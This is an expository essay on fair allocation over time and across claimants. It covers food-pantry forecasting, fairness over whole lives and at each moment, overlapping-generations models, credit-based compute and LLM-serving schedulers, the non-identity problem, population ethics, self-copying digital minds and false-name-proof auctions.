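All these methods depend on a forecast, and the guarantees for Guarded-Hope hold only if attendance stays within the estimated range. The table shows what can happen when it doesn't, using the truck with 1,100 kilos and ten stops. The staff expect 100 people at each stop and never revise that forecast, and each person can use up to 3 kilos. "Proportional rule" refers to the one from Manshadi and colleagues.

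| People at each stop | Shares under Guarded-Hope | Left over | Shares under the proportional rule | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.2 kilos for all | 260 kilos | 1.1 kilos at the first stop, rising to 2.9 at the last | None |
| 100 | 1 or 1.2 kilos | 20 kilos | 1.1 kilos for all | None |
| 130 | 1 kilo at eight stops, 0.5 at the ninth, none at the last | None | 1.1 kilos at the first stop, falling to 0.5 at the last | None |

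When fewer people come than expected, Guarded-Hope keeps shares equal but wastes almost a quarter of the food, while the proportional rule uses all of it but gives the last stop more than twice as much as the first. When more people come than expected, Guarded-Hope leaves the last stop with nothing. The proportional rule does better in this case because it always reserves some food for the people still expected.

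Revising the forecast along the way helps. Sinclair and colleagues describe a version of Guarded-Hope that updates its estimate of how many people are still to come, although it sets both guardrails before the trip. In the simulated epidemics, Manshadi and colleagues tested forecasts that were wrong by about 25 per cent on average. Under their rule, the lowest fill rate still averaged about 78 per cent whether the forecast was too high or too low. When the forecast was too high, the best fixed promise fell from 100 to 49 per cent of need, which left 22 per cent of the supplies unused. When it was too low, a more elaborate method that calculates the best plan from the full forecast dropped from 79 to 74 per cent, because it sometimes left almost nothing for the last place. These tests changed only one assumption at a time in an otherwise correct model, so they don't show how well the rule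 would work in a kind of epidemic that the model left out.

Better data could help a pantry decide how much waste to accept. Attendance records for each visit would show how closely turnout at different sites rises and falls together, which strongly affects how large a reserve the pantry needs. The pantry would also have to know what happens to the leftovers. The model counts everything on the truck after the last stop as waste, although food that keeps, such as rice, could go out on the next truck.

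How much to leave unused also depends on how much a smaller share hurts families. If they manage about as well with 10 per cent less food, small inequalities are worth accepting to reduce waste, but running out before the last stop is still much worse. A pantry could test this by varying the permitted envy from month to month and asking families whether their food lasted until the next visit. This would not settle whether inequality matters when it harms nobody, as when the first day's visitors take home extra food that would otherwise rot.

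## Fair at each moment or fair over a whole stay

A food pantry that returns every few weeks can treat families alike in two ways. It can give every family the same amount at each visit, or it can let the amounts differ and even them out over the months that each family keeps coming. The pantry can meet both standards when every family needs the same amount every time. The standards conflict when needs change, or when a family leaves before the pantry has made up for an earlier small share.

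### Equality between lives or between moments

Philosophers ask the same question about whole lives. On the complete-lives view, we should compare what people get between birth and death, so an inequality today is acceptable if it balances out later. The main argument for this view is that the same person lives through the good years and the bad ones, so a good decade can compensate for a bad one. The view also explains why few people object when a town spends more on schooling children than on schooling their grandparents, who already had theirs.

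Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in *Equality and Time* (1989). He imagined a feudal society in which nobles and peasants change places every ten years. Everyone's life goes equally well overall, but at any time some people dominate others. If this society still seems unjust, equality between complete lives can't be all that matters. McKerlie proposed comparing simultaneous segments, the parts of people's lives that fall within the same period. On this view, it is unjust for the old to be poor while the young around them live well, even if the old were once comfortable and the young will one day be poor.

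Comparing simultaneous segments has odd results too. Suppose two people will each have a toothache for one day. If they have it on different days, one of them is worse off each day. Moving both toothaches to the same day would remove the inequality without helping either person. Larry Temkin, who discusses both views in *Inequality* (1993), also considers comparing corresponding stages of life, such as one person's childhood with another's. By that standard, nothing is wrong with the toothaches if both people have them at the same age, but nothing is wrong with poverty in old age either, as long as every generation suffers it.

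Another reason to judge fairness over whole lives is that people are responsible for their own choices. *No-Envy and Efficiency in an Overlapping Generation Model* points out that a standard applied at each moment would let someone who saved nothing when young complain about having less than a neighbour who saved. This is a good objection when people chose how to spread their consumption over time, but it is weaker when the allocator chose for them, as in McKerlie's feudal society.

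### Young and old in one economy

Equality at each moment can also make everyone worse off. *Equity and Efficiency in Overlapping Generations Economies* (Shinotsuka, Suga and colleagues, 2005) shows this with a model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1958. Everyone lives for two periods, earning one unit of food when young and nothing when old. The food spoils, so the old can eat only what the young give them. Everyone has the same tastes, and each generation is larger than the one before by a fraction n.

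If nobody may envy anyone alive at the same time, the young and the old must eat equal amounts in every period. For each old person there are 1 + n young people, who produce 1 + n units for 2 + n people to share. Everyone therefore eats

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

in each of the two periods of their life. This is half a unit if the population is constant and two thirds of a unit if it doubles with every generation.

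The lifetime standard requires only that nobody prefer another person's whole life, counting what they ate when young and when old. Suppose the population is constant, and someone who eats C₁ when young and C₂ when old has a lifetime utility of ln C₁ + 0.5 ln C₂, so that food in old age counts for half as much. Eating half a unit in each period gives a utility of −1.04. Eating two thirds of a unit when young and one third when old gives −0.95, which is as good as having 6 per cent more food in both periods of the equal split. Every generation gains and nobody envies another's life, but the young always have twice as much as the old.

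Momentary equality is efficient only if people who eat equal amounts in both periods would trade one unit of food in youth for exactly 1 + n units in old age. With the utility function above, they would want two units in return, so the population would have to double every generation. At any other growth rate, a different plan would make everyone better off.

The model is also relevant to pensions. Someone who gives up a third of a unit when young and gets a third back when old has earned a return of zero. If the population grows at rate n, there are more young people to support each old one, and every generation can get back 1 + n times what it gave. Shinotsuka and colleagues also consider requiring every generation to earn the same return. They prove that if this return isn't negative, it must equal n, and consumption when young must be the same for every generation, as must consumption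 when old.

### What changes when there is a first generation

Time in this model has no beginning, so everyone who gets only a third of a unit when old has already had two thirds when young. If an actual country switched from equal shares to this plan, people who were already old would have had half a unit when young and would now get only a third. Because they would lose from the switch, equal shares are efficient when there is a first old generation and food counts for more when people are young.

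The result is different if people care more about food in old age. With a utility of 0.5 ln C₁ + ln C₂, the best plan that treats every generation alike gives a third of a unit to the young and two thirds to the old. Switching to this plan from equal shares helps the first old people and everyone after them, so equal shares are inefficient even with a first generation, as long as there is no last one. A last generation would give up food when young and never get any back. *No-Envy and Efficiency in an Overlapping Generation Model* shows that when time has both a beginning and an end, any plan that uses all the food and treats each generation alike is efficient, because every change hurts either the first old person or the last young one.

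Lifetime no envy can also conflict with efficiency because of the first generation. Dubey and Ruscitti (2024), in *Fair Allocations in an Overlapping Generations Economy*, find that when all generations have the same tastes, whether the two conflict depends on how much the first old people ate when they were young, compared with what the young eat under the best plan that treats every generation alike.

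In the original example, that plan gives the young two thirds of a unit. If the first old people had half a unit when young, the allocator can give everyone half a unit in both periods, which is efficient and causes no envy. If they had 0.8 units instead, giving every later generation 0.8 units when young and 0.2 when old would prevent envy, but it would be inefficient, because switching to two thirds and one third would help everybody. The first old people would then have had 0.8 units when young and a third when old, and all later generations would envy them. Dubey and Ruscitti also show that if tastes change in certain ways from one generation to the next, efficiency and the absence of envy don't conflict, whatever the first old people had.

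### Treating people with the same tastes alike

When tastes can differ freely, even a modest form of lifetime equality may be impossible. *No-Envy and Efficiency in an Overlapping Generation Model* proves this with four people, one born in each of four consecutive periods. The food supply is again one unit per period, shared between one young person and one old person. Aldo and Bea care only about what they eat when old, while Carl and Dina care only about what they eat when young.

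When Aldo is old, Bea is young and doesn't care about food, so efficiency requires that Aldo get the whole unit. Likewise, Dina must get the whole unit when young, because Carl is old by then and doesn't care about food. If people with the same tastes must do equally well, Bea must get a whole unit when old, like Aldo, and Carl must get a whole unit when young, like Dina. But Bea is old when Carl is young, and there is only one unit to share.

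In *Equity and efficiency in an overlapping generation model*, Isaac and Piacquadio (2015) show that efficient allocation and equal treatment of people with the same tastes can conflict in this way across generations. They instead propose an equal-split guarantee, which applies the equal-division lower bound to whole lives, so that nobody does worse than under an equal split. The guarantee allows Bea and Carl to share their unit equally while Aldo and Dina each get a whole one, but Aldo then does twice as well as Bea only because he was born one period earlier. In the example with a constant population and no first generation, the guarantee also allows giving each person two thirds when young and one third when old, since everyone prefers this to two halves.

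An allocator can also limit which lives it compares. *Intergenerational Egalitarianism* (Piacquadio, 2014) studies generations that each live for one period and consume several goods. Suppose the first generation has two units of grain and one of timber. Any grain it leaves for the second generation shrinks by half, and any timber doubles. If the first generation prefers timber and the second prefers grain, it may still be efficient for the first to eat all the grain and leave all the timber. Each generation then has two units of the good it likes less and envies the other.

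Piacquadio finds that an allocator facing this kind of conflict must choose between two options. It can apply strong standards of equality to generations close in time and accept large inequalities between distant ones, or it can apply a weaker standard to all generations and accept some inequality between neighbouring ones. The first option is attractive if equality matters mainly between people who are alive at the same time, as it does on the simultaneous-segments view. It is harder to defend if being born in a distant century should make no difference.

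For a fixed group that receives new indivisible goods every day, an allocator can sometimes meet both standards approximately. *Temporal Fair Division* assumes that the allocator knows all future goods and everyone's tastes, and counts a division as fair if one person's envy of another would end when one good was removed from the other's share. With two people, the allocator can make each day's division fair and keep the running total fair at the end of every day. With more people, it can't always keep the running total fair, even if it ignores whether each day's division is fair. It can still make each day's division fair and ensure that, by the end, everyone is within one good of a proportional share.

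### Karma and banked credit

Operators of shared computers face the same choice without knowing what users will need later. Many divide capacity equally at each moment among the users who want it, and give whatever one user doesn't need to the others. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example of how unequal the totals can become. Xavier, Yara and Zoe each contribute one unit of capacity per round to a shared pool. Xavier and Yara want two units in each of three rounds, while Zoe wants nothing in the first two and six units in the third. Each wants six units in total. Xavier and Yara share Zoe's unit in the first two rounds, but in the third all three get one unit each, so Xavier and Yara end up with four units each and Zoe with one.

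Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, present a scheduler that remembers what people gave up. It guarantees each user a fraction α of their equal share and puts the rest into a common pool. In each round:

1. Every user receives free credits equal to the part of their share that went into the pool.
2. A user who needs less than the guaranteed amount lends out the difference and earns one credit for each unit that somebody borrows.
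3. Users who need more than the guaranteed amount borrow from the pool and from lenders, at a price of one credit per unit. Whoever has the most credits comes first.

If α is zero in the example, Zoe gets all 3 units in the third round, and everyone ends with a total of 3. If α is one half, Xavier and Yara get half a unit each in the third round, so they end with 3.5 each and Zoe ends with 2. If α is one, the totals are 4, 4 and 1, as before. The operator can use α to choose how much equality at each moment to give up for more equal totals.

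Vuppalapati and colleagues prove their guarantees only for α = 0 and assume that nobody runs out of credits. Under these conditions, Karma in every round leaves no capacity idle if somebody wants it, and makes the smallest cumulative total any user has received as large as past allocations allow. Nobody can gain by asking for more than they need, though a user can gain up to 50 per cent by asking for less, but only if they know everyone's future needs. With 100 users, someone who asks for less and guesses those needs wrong could end up with about a fiftieth of what they would have had by being honest.

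They tested Karma with α at one half, using the changing memory needs of 100 customers of the database company Snowflake over 900 one-second rounds. With equal division in each round, the fastest user's work ran 4.3 times as fast as the slowest user's. Karma reduced this ratio to 1.8, while the whole system did about as much work as before. Credits also give people a reason to release capacity they don't need. In another test, some users always claimed at least their full share. When they switched to honest requests, the fraction of their needs that Karma met rose by 17 to 60 per cent.

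### Paying only for what others used

Karma can leave people worse off than if they had never joined. Suppose Xavier and Yara are the only two people sharing a machine, and each contributes one unit per round. In the first round, Xavier needs one unit and Yara needs nothing, so her unit sits idle. In the second round, Xavier needs one unit and Yara needs two. With α at zero, Karma gives Yara 1.5 units and Xavier half a unit, because she has had less so far. Xavier loses half of his own share even though he never used any of Yara's.

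Zahedi and Freeman therefore propose that people earn credit only for capacity that others used. Their method, LendRecoup, gives Xavier and Yara one unit each in the second round, because nobody used the unit Yara left idle. In the example with Zoe, it gives her all three units in the last round, because Xavier and Yara had borrowed two units from her.

They compared the methods in simulations of 50 users over 500 rounds, based on records from a Google cluster. Each user's contribution equalled their average need. Under Karma, with α at one half, about 36 per cent of users got less than their contribution would have given them, though the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent. Nobody lost under LendRecoup. But relative to their contributions, the least-served user got 26 per cent as much as the best-served one under LendRecoup, compared with 39 per cent under Karma and 8 per cent under equal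 division in each round. Repaying only actual loans, as LendRecoup does, therefore protects those who join but leaves larger differences between users than Karma does.

LendRecoup doesn't remove every reason to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no method can treat users anonymously, leave no wanted capacity idle, repay loans in this way and also be strategyproof. In their proof, a user claims to need nothing in the first round, lends out their unit and later recovers more than they lent, which raises their total from 4 to 4.5. Under LendRecoup, though, nobody can get more in the current round by lying about their current need.

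### The Virtual Token Counter and idle time

The opposite approach gives no credit for time away. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Virtual Token Counter for servers that run one language model for many clients. The server adds up the tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes for each client. An output token counts twice as much as an input token because it takes more resources to produce. Whenever there is room for another request, the server takes one from the waiting client with the lowest count.

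A client who had been away for an hour would otherwise have a very low count, and the server would favour them until they caught up. The method prevents this by raising a returning client's count to at least the lowest count among the clients already waiting. A client whose count is already higher keeps it, so the extra service they received earlier still counts against them.

The main guarantee is that when two clients both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in the service they receive can't exceed a fixed limit, however long the period lasts. The limit depends on the server's memory and the maximum length of a request. For the small server in the main tests, it was about 40,000 weighted tokens, or roughly 50 requests of the size that Sheng and colleagues often used. A method that never interrupts a request and never leaves room unused while requests are waiting can't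 guarantee a difference smaller than half this limit.

Sheng and colleagues also tested a version of the Virtual Token Counter that doesn't raise the counts of returning clients. For five minutes, one client sent a modest number of requests every other minute while another kept the server busy. Then both began to send more than their share. The version without the adjustment favoured the first client, who had used less earlier, while the Virtual Token Counter served both equally. Sheng and colleagues consider favouring the first client a failure, but Karma is designed to do something close to that. The two methods have different aims, so the experiment can't show which is right.

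They also ran a ten-minute test based on requests to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, treating each of 27 models as a client. The largest gap in service was 368 under the Virtual Token Counter, compared with 760 when the server took requests in order of arrival. Both methods processed nearly 780 tokens per second. Limiting each client to five requests per minute reduced the largest gap to 144 but also cut throughput to 340 tokens per second. As in the pantry example, this limit made shares more equal but left more capacity unused.

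### From equal service to equal finishing times

Later schedulers relax equality at each moment in different ways. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule against saving up unused service but lets the server group requests that begin with the same text, so that it can process that text once and reuse the result. Each client has an allowance, and the server picks the requests that reuse the most text from clients who have some allowance left. It refills the allowances when every waiting client has used theirs up. Larger allowances save more work but permit larger gaps in service between clients. In tests, this method processed up to 2.87 times as much as the Virtual Token Counter.

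Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Justitia* that users care about when their work is finished, not whether they have an equal share at every moment. Suppose two jobs arrive together and each needs the whole machine for 100 seconds. If they share it equally, both finish after 200 seconds. If they run one after the other, the first finishes after 100 seconds and the second after 200. Their scheduler estimates the order in which jobs would finish under equal sharing, then runs them in that order, giving each as much of the machine as it can use. They tested it on AI agents, programs that split a task into many requests to a language model. On average, agents finished in 57.5 per cent less time than under the Virtual Token Counter. About 8 per cent of agents finished later, by less than 10 per cent on average.

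This is a strong argument against momentary equality for jobs whose results are useless until the whole job is finished. It is weaker for conversations, where users want each reply promptly. It also depends on predicting how much work a new job will need.

*Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another successor, counts less service against a client for a request that has waited a long time or will take long to run, which gives the client higher priority later. The scheduler also considers how efficiently each client's requests use the hardware. Wei and colleagues report up to 1.3 times the output of the Virtual Token Counter and 13 per cent more fairness, though their fairness measure includes their own view of what clients should receive equally.

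*FREESH* (2025) compares how much of each client's work the server finishes within a set window, which falls between judging fairness at a single moment and over a whole stay. Its scheduler raises a request's priority as its deadline approaches, so short requests can't delay a long one forever.

Strict equality at every moment still wastes capacity. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) describes a method that starts a batch of requests together and admits no others until the longest one is finished. This method satisfies the strictest version of the paper's fairness condition, but it processes few requests because much of the machine sits idle. The paper proposes a second method that adds short requests, up to a limit the operator chooses, and processes considerably more.

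### Length of stay, survival and gaming

Equal totals make most sense when people stay for a long time and their needs rise and fall. A research team that lends its processors in March can use the credit in June. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) studies a related scheme in which people bid credits for priority. It describes the scheme as best suited to allocations that happen often and continue indefinitely, and where charging money would be inappropriate. Its example is traffic, where a driver can give way today and go first another day when they are in a hurry. Vuppalapati and colleagues write that fairness is "relatively ill-defined" when users come and go quickly. For someone who uses a server once, equal treatment while they are there may be the only kind of fairness possible.

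When users stay for different lengths of time, it is also unclear what should be equal. Suppose two users have each received 100 units over 100 rounds, and a third joins. If the allocator tried to equalise totals, the newcomer would take all three units of capacity in each of the next 33 rounds. Karma avoids this by giving a newcomer the average number of credits among existing users, so the newcomer starts level with a user who has lent as much as they have borrowed. This in effect equalises users' shares for the time they are present, not their totals since the system began.

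When the stay is a human life, however, the dispute is often about its length. On the complete-lives view, a 30-year-old who needs a liver has a stronger claim than an equally ill 65-year-old, because the older patient has already had 35 more years. The momentary view gives them equal claims, because they are equally badly off now. A transplant service that removes age from its score moves towards the momentary view, even if its reasons are medical.

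A promise to make up for a small share later is less valuable to someone who may leave first. A user with a 50 per cent chance of leaving before they can use their credit gets back, on average, only half of each unit they lend. Some losses can't be made up. A double ration next month doesn't undo a week of hunger, so a pantry has good reason to guarantee a minimum at every visit, even if it evens out the rest over time. Karma's guaranteed fraction provides the same kind of minimum for computing.

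Survival also affects how best to divide food between young and old. Suppose again that the number of people born in each generation is constant and that food in old age counts for half as much, this time because only half of all people live to be old. There are then two young people for every old one. The plan with the highest expected utility gives everyone two thirds of a unit, so equality at each moment is efficient after all. Lifetimes are still unequal, because half the people die before they get their second share and cannot be compensated later.

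People can game both standards, but banked credit gives them more ways to do it. Under Karma, a heavy borrower could close an account and open a new one with average credits, which would cancel the debt. A company can prevent this among its own departments, but a public service often can't tell who is behind an account. Under LendRecoup, someone could borrow heavily and leave for good, and the lenders might never recover everything they lent. Zahedi and Freeman assume a fixed group, so their guarantees don't cover borrowers who leave.

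The Virtual Token Counter gives people much less to gain by leaving and returning. Time away earns no credit, and clients who return under the same name keep their debt. Returning under a new name clears it, but the debt is usually small because the counts of waiting clients stay close together. Clients can still gain by running several accounts at once, as they can under any equal division among users. The method also disadvantages honest clients with irregular needs, such as a small firm that sends most of its requests on the last day of the month. The firm gets no credit for the weeks when others used its share, even if it paid the same fee as everyone else. Banked credit is therefore fairer for paying customers who stay for years under verified names, while there is more reason to ignore past usage in a free service open to anyone.

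## What is owed to claimants who may never exist

A storekeeper who holds back rice may be saving it for a family that lives nearby and hasn't come yet, or for a child who will be born next year whatever the storekeeper does. If the size of the reserve affects how many children people have, the rice may also be for someone who will exist only because of the reserve.

The family nearby raises no new problem of principle, since the storekeeper lacks only information about whether and when it will come. The case of the child who will be born anyway is nearly as simple. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He has harmed that child, because the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed if he had buried the glass safely. Likewise, a storekeeper who gives everything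 away today leaves next year's child worse off than they would have been. If the birth is uncertain, the storekeeper can multiply the loss by the probability of the birth, as planners do with the risk of extinction.

This reasoning breaks down for people whose existence depends on the allocation.

### When the allocation decides who will exist

In the earlier example of the village by the lake, welfare levels are (8, 4, 4, …) under heavy fishing and (6, 5, 5, …) under light fishing. The choice of plan also makes small differences to the hours people work, the partners they meet and when they conceive children. Parfit argues that you would never have existed if you had not been conceived within a month of when you were, because any child your parents had instead would have grown from different cells. These differences spread, and after a century or two, nobody living in the village under one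 plan would have existed under the other.

Someone who lives there in 300 years, after heavy fishing, has a welfare of 4. They can't complain that light fishing would have given them 5, because under light fishing they would not have existed. If their life is worth living, heavy fishing was not worse for them. Most people still think it would be wrong for the village to deplete the lake. The difficulty of explaining why is called the non-identity problem.

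Envy-freeness doesn't explain this, because it compares claimants only within a single outcome. Later villagers may envy the first generation under either plan, but no outcome contains both the people who would have 4 and the people who would have 5, so neither group can envy the other. Proportionality has a further problem, because the allocator may be choosing how many claimants there are. Dividing a stock equally among 10 people passes the test, and so does dividing the same stock equally among 20 if the allocator brings about a population of that size. Population monotonicity doesn't help either, since it restricts how shares change when someone joins but not whether to cause anyone to join.

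### Does anyone have a complaint?

On a person-affecting view, a choice can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Some philosophers, including David Boonin, conclude that distant generations give the village no reason to fish lightly. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his suggestion that our intuition misleads us here because low welfare usually does mean that someone has been made worse off. It replies that people who fully understand the difference between low welfare and being made worse off still object to depletion.

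Others still require that somebody have a complaint, but change what counts as one. David Velleman argues that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances. An allocator would then have to guarantee a minimum share to whoever comes to exist. Parfit objects that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right if respecting it would have meant that they never existed. On this view, enslaved parents also seem to do wrong by having a child, even though they could not give any child a freer life. And if the minimum is 3, the right gives the village no reason to prefer 5 to 4.

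On impersonal views, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. Parfit proposes that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the one in which people are worse off is worse. A generation with a welfare of 4 is therefore worse than an equally large one with 5, whoever the people are. This solves the village's problem as long as its choice doesn't affect how many people will live.

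A claim can also belong to a position instead of a particular person. A reserve that sets aside a share for the seventh person to arrive already works this way. So do the theorems about generations, which compare the third generation under two plans whether or not it contains the same people in both. On this approach, the village owes a healthy lake to whoever lives there in 2300.

Parfit considers a similar move in the case of a 14-year-old girl who has a child now, though she could have waited several years and given a different child a better start. We might say that her decision was worse for "her child", meaning whichever child she has. Parfit replies that once the child is born, the phrase refers to that particular child, for whom the decision was not worse. He compares this to praising a general for always being on the winning side when the general changes sides whenever he is about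 to lose. A principle about "her child" in the broad sense may be right, but it is new and needs its own defence.

The objection is less damaging for institutions than for parents. A fishery or pension fund has to make its rules before it knows whom they will cover, and it can have duties to its future members, whoever they turn out to be. But claims attached to places share the main limit of Parfit's proposal. If the allocator also decides how many places there will be, it can't decide whether to create a twentieth place by asking what it owes to that place, because a place that nobody ever fills has no claim.

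Parfit worried about how people would use his argument. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a passage in which he asks whether discussions of social policy should ignore the point about identity, and says he would be tempted to suppress it. Tim Mulgan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, goes further and suggests that a society should teach its members two convenient errors: that the same people will exist whatever it does, and that nothing is wrong unless it is worse for someone. The errors cancel out, so people who believe both will look after a resource such as a lake.

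### Ten people or twenty

Suppose a planner is deciding how many homes to build on an island. The next generation will have either 10 or 20 people, who will share a fixed stock of resources equally. With 10 people, each has a welfare of 10. With 20, each has a welfare of 6 rather than 5, because the half of the share each person loses is worth less to them than the half they keep. A life with zero welfare is only just worth living.

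If the same 10 people would be born either way, a person-affecting view favours building homes for 10 people rather than 20. Adding another 10 people would make the first 10 worse off, and nobody is worse off for not being born. If the number of homes changes who is born, the view gives no reason to object to either plan.

Impersonal views count welfare in different ways. The total view adds it up, and the average view divides the total by the number of people. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding, so that a new life improves the outcome only if it is better than c. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber developed a fourth approach, rank-discounting, which they first applied to a fixed population and later extended to populations of different sizes. It lines people up from worst off to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

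w₁ + βw₂ + β²w₃ + …,

where w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person and β is between 0 and 1. Their general formula also has a critical level, which is zero in this example.

| Way of counting | 10 people | 20 people | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 120 | 20 people |
| Average | 10 | 6 | 10 people |
| Critical level, c = 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 people |
| Rank-discounted, β = 0.9 | 65.1 | 52.7 | 10 people |

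The last two results depend on the numbers chosen. A critical level below 2 would favour 20 people, and so would a β above about 0.96.

Each method has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If the stock could support 1,000 people at a welfare of 0.2, the total would be 200, and the total view would rank this population above either of the planner's options. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it, but counts adding people at −9 as an improvement if everyone else has a terrible life at −10. With c = 3, the critical-level view ranks one miserable life at −5 above 20 lives at 2, because the scores are −8 and −20.

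Rank-discounting avoids the repugnant conclusion because the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.9, even an infinite population with a welfare of 0.2 each scores no more than 2. But the worst-off person always has the largest weight, so adding someone at the bottom reduces the weight of everyone above. If 10 people each have a welfare of 10, adding an eleventh without affecting their welfare makes the outcome worse unless the new person's welfare is at least 6.5.

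Some philosophers respond that the repugnant conclusion is not so repugnant, or that nearly every plausible view leads to some version of it. Others combine several values. Jeff McMahan considers a couple who could have a happy third child at some cost to their two existing children. The new child's happiness is a reason to have it, which the couple must weigh against the burden on the siblings. This seems sensible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has explained in enough detail how to balance such reasons, which makes the approach hard to test.

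The disagreement mostly disappears if all 20 people already exist. Giving the whole stock to 10 of them leaves the other 10 with nothing. If the welfare of those left out falls to −5, all four methods rank dividing the stock among all 20 higher. An allocator therefore needs to find out whether the extra claimants' existence depends on its decision before it chooses a method. For example, a hospital can't justify leaving sick people out of its figures by saying that it prefers a high average, because those people already exist.

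### Claimants who copy themselves

Ten claimants who share a stock equally get 10 per cent each. If one of them makes 90 copies of itself and every copy counts as a claimant, there are 100 claimants. The original and its copies together then get 91 per cent of the stock, and each of the other nine gets 1 per cent.

Human populations grow slowly, but software can be copied as fast as there is hardware to run it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would follow if some software had experiences and interests that mattered morally. Suppose a state has a million dollars a year for a basic income, which gives 50 people 20,000 dollars each. If 950 digital minds join them, the equal share falls to 1,000 dollars, which may keep a digital mind running but not a human being alive. Spending the money to sustain as much life as possible is no better for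 humans, because the cost of keeping one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. An auction is less vulnerable to copying than equal division, since copies without money can't outbid anyone, but it wouldn't save people who have no income either.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could reproduce as fast as digital minds, making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that societies would limit this. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. Someone who made duplicates of themselves might have to share a single vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

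These remedies distribute the burden differently. If the copies had to share their original's goods as well as its vote, the other nine claimants would keep their tenths, but each of the 91 minds would have only about 0.11 per cent of the stock. That is fair to the original, who chose to make the copies, but not to the copies, who had no choice. The argument from solidarity, that nobody should lose out because of when or how they joined, applies to them as much as to a third child. A bond avoids this problem by making the original set aside resources in advance. If a decent life takes half a per cent of the stock, the original's tenth would support 20 minds, including itself.

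Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a society where people can mass-produce minds to support any cause must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. They also suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegal copies to discourage people from making them. They favour compromise in dividing resources. If digital minds made the economy vastly richer, giving them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent might be nearly ideal on the total view and still at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. Elsewhere they tentatively suggest a much larger share for existing humanity, such as 10 per cent.

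*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* disputes several of these steps. Disabled people often receive benefits that others don't, and few people call this unfair discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. The post also argues that the 90 per cent figure is poorly supported. The figure presumably relies on extra wealth doing little for people who are already rich, but Bostrom has himself suggested that future technology might give humans expensive new ways to live better.

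The point about need is a good answer to the worry about equal stipends, but it doesn't limit the number of claimants. In the example, paying each human 20,000 dollars and each digital mind 1,000 would cost 1.95 million dollars, nearly twice the budget. Without a limit on copying, the state would eventually have to leave some needs unmet.

The post also questions whether anyone has a duty to create such minds. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict person-affecting view denies this duty but also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The post replies that creating happy people could be neutral even if some choices are wrong without being worse for anyone. The village could then care about its lake without having to fill the shore with people. John Broome identified a problem with this kind of neutrality. If adding someone at a welfare of 5 leaves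 the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person at 6, the two outcomes must be equally good, even though the person is better off at 6.

Counting copies is also harder than counting people. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. In the later paper they hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. An allocator could accept this and still give the two runs a single claim, at least until their lives diverged. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that the list of propositions is too anthropomorphic, as if it were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to new circumstances. This objection has some merit for minds that can pause, merge or restart from an earlier state, because giving each claimant an equal share requires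 a stable count of claimants.

### What it costs to stop false names

Claimants who can't copy themselves can still pretend to be several people by opening extra accounts. A false name has no needs, so the allocator only has to make sure nobody gains by using one. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) defines an auction as false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under one name is a bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do.

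The standard strategyproof auction for several goods, in which each winner pays for the loss they cause to others, fails this test. Suppose Gita values each of two machines at 7 dollars, so the pair is worth 14 to her. Hugo's job needs both machines, and he would pay 12 for the pair but nothing for one. Under her own name, Gita wins both and pays 12, the value that Hugo loses. If she instead bids 7 for one machine under each of two names, both names win. If one of the names were absent, Hugo would win the pair, worth 12 to him. With both present, Gita's other name appears to be a separate bidder who gets a machine worth 7. Each name therefore pays the difference of 5, and Gita gets both machines for 10.

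Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for several different goods can be both false-name-proof and always efficient. Suppose an auction were both, and Hugo bids 12 for a pair of machines. If two other people each bid 7 for one machine, they must win, because 14 is more than 12. Each would still have won with any bid above 5, so neither can be charged more than about 5. Gita could pose as both people, so she must also be able to buy the pair for about 10 under her own name. If she really values each machine at 5.50, Hugo should win, because 12 is more than 11. But by claiming to value each at 7, she gets both for about 10 and gains about a dollar.

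The difficulty comes from bidders like Hugo, who want a whole package or nothing. The standard auction is safe if a bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This is true of identical units when nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. An example is hours on a machine for people with many separate jobs.

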